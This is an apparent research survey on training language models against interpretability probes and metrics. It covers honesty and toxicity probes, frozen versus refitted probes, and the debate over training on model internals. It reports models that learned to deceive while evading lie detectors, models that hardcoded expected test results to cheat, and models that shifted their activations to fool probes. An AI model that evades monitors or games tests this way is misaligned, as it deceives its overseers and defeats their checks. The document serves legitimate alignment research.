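The Hapax model's accuracy at repeating random sequences was 66% lower than an ordinary model's. The prefix-matching score was not used in training, so it provided an independent check. It also fell, averaging 40% across the ten highest-scoring heads, compared with 61% in the ordinary model. Of the 24 tasks that required picking an answer out of the text and showed a significant difference between the models, the Hapax model did worse on 23. Many abilities that don't depend on copying survived or improved. For example, the Hapax model was better at naming a country's capital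 after seeing a few examples with other countries.

Hapax still didn't remove induction heads completely. One head kept a score near 100%. A stricter version treated similar tokens as repeats and ignored 52.5% of the training tokens, but the top ten heads still averaged 36%. The researchers suspect that some of the pattern forms almost automatically. Models need heads that record the previous token anyway, for tasks such as joining pieces of words. When the researchers inserted the output of a layer containing such a head into an untrained network, the network's highest prefix-matching score rose from 0.076 to 0.122.

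The clean metric also needed checking against behaviour. When Şahin and colleagues replaced each head's output with its average, they found that six of the ten highest-scoring heads in the Hapax model had been making the correct copy less likely, even though they had the attention pattern of induction heads. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) reports the opposite mismatch in models with a different architecture, which had four induction heads on sequences of 128 tokens, compared with 13 to 15 in ordinary models, but were better at copying.

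Other methods of changing the training signal have had mixed results. *Patterning* (2026) changed the weight of selected tokens in the loss. Suppressing them almost entirely prevented induction heads from forming, at least by the prefix-matching score, and emphasising them made the heads form sooner. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), which traces heads to the training examples that promote them, found signs of compensation in a 160-million-parameter model, where some heads weakened considerably while others grew stronger. In a 14-million-parameter model, the heads mostly changed in the same direction. Researchers who intervene on the data therefore still need to check heads other than the ones they meant to weaken.

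Leaving the metric out of the loss avoids the pressure that produced the off-by-one copying, and lets developers still use the metric to check the result. But it doesn't show that the metric is robust to training, so success with Hapax isn't progress on level 3. Hapax also requires developers to know which predictions encourage the model to learn the feature. For induction heads, they can find these by searching for repeated pairs of tokens, but there is no similar search for the parts of a dataset that might teach a model to care about gold coins.

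## Training against probes that read a model's activations

A probe can learn a rough formula for honesty from examples, though nobody has written one by hand as they have for copying heads. Researchers collect answers labelled honest or dishonest, run the model on them and record its activations at a chosen layer. They fit a weighted sum of those activations that is high for dishonest answers and low for honest ones. They can then calculate this sum for any new answer and use gradient descent to train the model to lower it.

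Probes became popular in the second half of the 2010s. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Understanding AI from the Inside* how researchers used them to test whether a layer's activations contained facts such as sentence length. They urge care about what such a finding proves, because a probe can pick up information that the model never uses.

A probe for one concept at chosen layers tests a best-case property. A low score means only that the probe's weighted sum of activations was low on the answers the researchers tried. The model might still represent its lies differently, or at another layer. Developers want a model that doesn't lie at all, so they have to test its behaviour separately.

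### Three ways to use the score

If the score is a loss term, gradient descent works backwards through the probe to the model's weights.

The probe's score can also be a reward in reinforcement learning, where the model writes several answers and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. No gradient has to pass through the probe, so the model finds high-scoring answers by trial and error. In 2024, Henry Papadatos and Rachel Freedman used a probe to penalise sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and sycophancy fell. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, cite this result as early evidence that such penalties can change behaviour.

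Finally, a probe can label preferences by picking the better of two answers. The model then learns to favour that answer, usually through direct preference optimisation (DPO). If the probe labels the answers before training starts, the model gains nothing by changing its activations afterwards.

### Training Qwen to be honest

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports an unusually direct test of probes as a loss term. Apart from a term that kept the model close to its original version, the probes supplied the whole training signal. They scored each token with

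z(h) = w · φ(h) + b,

where h is the list of activations at that token, and w and b are the numbers the researchers fitted. For a linear probe, φ(h) is simply h. For a non-linear probe it is ReLU(Eh + e), where E and e are also fitted and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. A positive z classifies the token as dishonest. Some versions used a group of probes and counted a token as dishonest if any of them gave a positive score.

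The model was Qwen3-14B, which reasons in writing before it answers. At each step it answered 16 prompts, and the researchers applied probes at layers 20 to 35. They minimised

total loss = average over tokens of [sum over probes of max(0, 1 + z)] + β × KL.

The first part is a hinge loss. A token with z = 2 adds 3 to it, and a token with z = −1 or less adds nothing, so this part stops affecting training on a token once its score is well on the honest side. KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how far the model's next-token probabilities on ordinary requests have moved from the original model's, and no part of the loss measures how good an answer is.

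The run lasted 30 steps. After each step, the researchers ran the same labelled answers through the changed model and updated the probes to fit the new activations. They call these probes continuously updated, unlike frozen probes, which stay as they were at the start.

They measured honesty with MASK, a benchmark that compares a model's statements under pressure with its answers to plain questions. The score is the share of prompts on which the model doesn't contradict its belief. For example, when asked plainly, Qwen agreed that *Tyrannosaurus rex* existed. When a user demanded an article proving that it never did, the original model made up whistleblowers and a declassified memo, but a trained version responded that the animal was real.

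The table also gives the AUROC of new linear probes that the researchers fitted after training. AUROC is the chance that a probe scores a random dishonest answer above a random honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Model | MASK honesty | New probe on its own kind of data | New probe on MASK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-14B | 0.47 | 0.99 | 0.73 |
| Trained against single linear probes | 0.63 | 0.98 | 0.72 |
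| Trained against groups of non-linear probes | 0.70 | 0.99 | 0.69 |

Groups of linear probes did best on honesty, at 0.75. All these models kept at least 95% of the original model's average performance on tests of knowledge, mathematics and following instructions.

MASK is a good held-out measure because it tests behaviour and the probes were trained on a different dataset. But the researchers used only 100 prompts and reported the checkpoint that scored best on MASK, which probably makes the results look better than they are. The rise to 0.70 is still too large to dismiss, but the differences between the kinds of probe are less certain.

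### Why frozen probes fail

The researchers compared frozen and updated probes only for a different property, whether an answer is harmful. Training against a frozen linear probe lowered the harmfulness of Mistral 7B's answers from 0.73 to 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1, even though the probe's loss went to zero. Training against an updated probe lowered it to 0.06.

For example, suppose dishonest answers have a z of 2 and honest ones a z of −2. If training shifts the activations so that every z falls by 4, the dishonest answers now score −2 and add nothing to the loss. The model still answers dishonestly, and the two groups are as far apart as before. Something very similar happened with harmfulness, where the activations for harmful and harmless answers shifted in the same direction until the harmful ones had crossed the probe's fixed boundary.

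Refitting the probe on labelled examples cancels that gain. The labels stay the same, so the new probe puts its boundary between the two shifted groups, and dishonest answers score 2 again. To keep lowering the loss, the model has to make the activations for its own answers resemble those for the labelled honest answers, which it can do by writing honest answers. It could also process every lie as if it were honest, but then new probes could no longer separate the labelled examples, and in the Qwen experiment they still could.

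The updated harmfulness probes turned by as much as 90 degrees from their original direction, so no single probe stayed accurate throughout. The procedure of fitting a probe to labelled examples kept working, which makes it the best candidate here for a tool that is robust to training.

### What a new probe can and can't show

A high AUROC after training is reassuring because it means developers can still build a probe to audit the model. It doesn't show that the model has become honest, because honest and dishonest models can both distinguish lies from the truth. The evidence of better behaviour has to come from MASK.

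The main test of the new probes was also easy, because it used honest and dishonest answers from the dataset rather than lies that the trained model had written itself. On MASK, the probes' AUROC was only 0.73 even for the original model. A model could in principle keep the labelled lies readable while representing its own lies differently, and these probes might not detect this.

The loss doesn't describe a good answer, so training can also lower it in unwanted ways. Models trained against harmfulness probes explicitly refused in at most 1% of cases. They often changed the subject, filled an answer with placeholders, or produced repetitive or empty text. An empty answer is harmless but isn't what the developers wanted. The honesty-trained models stayed coherent and on topic, though honesty in MASK's sense doesn't guarantee accuracy. When defending *T. rex*, one trained model claimed that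 the first skeleton was "initially mislabeled as Diplodocus", which appears to be invented.

The change can also be shallow. When the researchers further trained four of the harmfulness models on 400 ordinary conversations, the improvement disappeared. One model's harmfulness score rose from 0.09 to 0.83. They don't report a similar test for honesty.

### Probes as judges of toxicity

Wehner and Fritz tried using probes both to label preferences and as a loss term when training Gemma-3-1B, a small Google model. To get the labels, they had the model write five replies to each toxic comment, and either a text classifier or the probes picked the least and most toxic replies. They then used DPO to train the model to prefer the least toxic reply. Before training, the model gave toxic replies 23% of the time.

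| What chose the replies | Toxic replies after training | AUROC of held-out probes | AUROC of new probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.994 | 0.992 |

Toxicity fell in every case, and training on the probes' choices seemed to leave the concept easier to read from the model's activations than training on the classifier's choices. Wehner and Fritz suspect that training on the probes' choices encourages the model to keep the features the probes use. The experiment needs repeating because they ran each setting once and tested 100 prompts. The classifier also counted the toxic replies, so the 11% result from training on its choices isn't independent.

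Adding a frozen probe to the loss achieved much less. Ordinary training on toxic comments raised toxicity to 38%, and training with the probe penalty raised it to 35%. The single training probe's AUROC was 0.942, compared with 0.974 without the penalty. Wehner and Fritz think that the scores of toxic and non-toxic replies fell together and mostly kept their order. AUROC depends only on that order, so it can stay high even when a monitor with a fixed threshold misses nearly all toxic replies.

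### When lying pays

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors Can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, studied a harder case than the Qwen experiment, which never rewarded the model for lying. Their simulated human labellers preferred a lie to the truth 73% of the time if the detector missed the lie, but preferred the truth 88% of the time if the detector caught it.

A lie that the detector catches with probability p therefore beats the truth in

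(1 − p) × 0.73 + p × 0.12

of comparisons, which is less than half once p exceeds about 0.38. A detector that catches most lies should thus make honesty the better policy on average. But a model that finds a kind of lie the detector always misses can go back to winning 73% of the time.

In reinforcement learning, a model keeps trying new answers, so it can find lies that the detector misses. Cundy and Gleave used a reinforcement learning method called GRPO and got models that evaded the detector and deceived more than 85% of the time. GRPO produced honest models if the detector caught enough lies or a strong enough KL term kept the model near its original version. DPO kept deception below 25% at realistic detection rates, probably because it trains the model on a fixed set of answers instead of having it try new ones.

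Cundy and Gleave examined one example closely and found that their detector mostly responded to whether an answer was true but relied partly on superficial patterns. They wrote an answer by hand that exploited those patterns. In a later talk, *Peril and Potentials of Training with Lie Detectors*, Cundy (2025) stressed that accurate detectors produced overwhelmingly honest models while poor ones backfired.

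In *The Obfuscation Atlas*, Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues (2026) looked for evasion in a more natural setting. They built a coding environment where models learn to cheat by writing the expected test results into their programs. A model trained against a deception probe could stay honest or keep deceiving. Deceptive models got past the probe by changing their activations or what they wrote. Refitting a probe addresses changes in activations more directly than changes in what the model writes.

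The blog post *The Probe Went Silent* (bigsnarfdude, 2026) highlights a control run in that study. Ordinary training on the coding task, with no probe penalty, reduced the AUROC of one set of deception probes from 0.991 to 0.376, which is worse than guessing. Training can evidently break a probe even when the probe isn't part of the training objective. Before attributing a probe's failure to Goodharting, researchers need to check that the probe still works on a model trained without the penalty.

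Researchers have also used probes as rewards to reduce hallucinations, the false statements that models present as fact. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* cites *Features as rewards*, by Aaditya Prasad and colleagues (2026), as an example. Hallucinations are convenient to study because researchers can check many of the statements against outside sources, which gives them a held-out measure that doesn't depend on probes.

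Whether training produces real change or evasion probably depends on which is easier to learn. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, makes this argument in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026). The probe has to be very robust if a model can do well only by breaking it, but if the model has a good alternative, the probe only has to be harder to break than the alternative is to learn. Qwen could satisfy both parts of its loss by being honest, so that experiment was a fairly gentle test, whereas Cundy and Gleave's models could score better by lying undetected. The type of probe may also matter. Wehner and Fritz cite work by Rohan Gupta and Erik Jenner in which models learned to evade standard linear probes but not two more elaborate designs.

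### Whether to train on internals at all

Some people think developers should never train against probes. In *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz argued that they should train a model only on its final output, never on the methods they use to inspect how it produced that output. Developers use those methods to detect misbehaviour, and training on them teaches the model to hide it when developers most need to see it.

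Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, calls this argument "100% right" in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026). He thinks the straightforward version is almost certainly a very bad idea for language models, unless interpretability tools improve so much that they can catch every bad thought. He defends research on a different design, based on the brain. Believing that a friend is suffering is enough to make people feel compassion, so he infers that the brain's reward system responds to the content of beliefs. But rewards directly change what people want, not what they believe. If an AI system kept beliefs and desires separate in this way, a probe could read the beliefs while its score trained only the desires, and no gradient would change the beliefs in ways that fool the probe. Language models don't have this separation. Byrnes later added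 that the system might still happen on a deception the probe misses and learn to repeat it, which is essentially what reinforcement learning allowed in Cundy and Gleave's experiment.

Nanda is more open to trying to train language models against probes, though he doesn't know whether doing so with the most advanced ones would do more good than harm. He argues that all training optimises some imperfect proxy for good behaviour, and he sees no fundamental reason to allow this for outputs but forbid it for internals. Some goals may be easier to specify using the model's internals, such as that it shouldn't behave well only because it knows it is in training. Researchers can find out how badly such training would damage interpretability tools.

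A commenter replied that the important thing is to have a detector left over after training. Developers who train on behaviour can still check the model's written reasoning and its activations. If they train on the activations and the bad behaviour disappears, they may just have hidden it in the activations too. The commenter also expected companies to assume that a useful method was safe until somebody proved otherwise. Nanda answered that "internals" covers many tools, and that non-linear probes might still work when linear ones fail. He added that nobody has yet built a lie detector he trusts, so it isn't clear how much developers would lose by training on activations. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, a post from April 2026, suggests using some of the available measures for training and reserving others for evaluation. The reserved measures would remain useful as a check, provided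 they don't share the weaknesses of the ones used in training.

The interpretability company Goodfire has a commercial interest in the answer because it has invested in this research. Its co-founder Thomas McGrath is one of Prasad's coauthors, and Nanda was responding partly to criticism of the company. Goodfire argues that developers now train a model first and find out afterwards whether it turned out as they hoped, but could learn to steer it during training instead.

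Nanda's main technical worry is about refitting the probe during training, the step that made the Qwen experiment work. He says researchers can probably fit a new probe after training against a frozen one. If they keep refitting the probe during training, he expects the model to eventually become hard to probe, although he grants that refitting would probably make the method more effective. The evidence so far is mostly against him, since new linear probes worked almost as well after training as before. But when the researchers discarded the harmfulness probe after every step and fitted another from scratch, some of the later layers became harder to probe. None of their probe-training runs lasted more than 50 steps.
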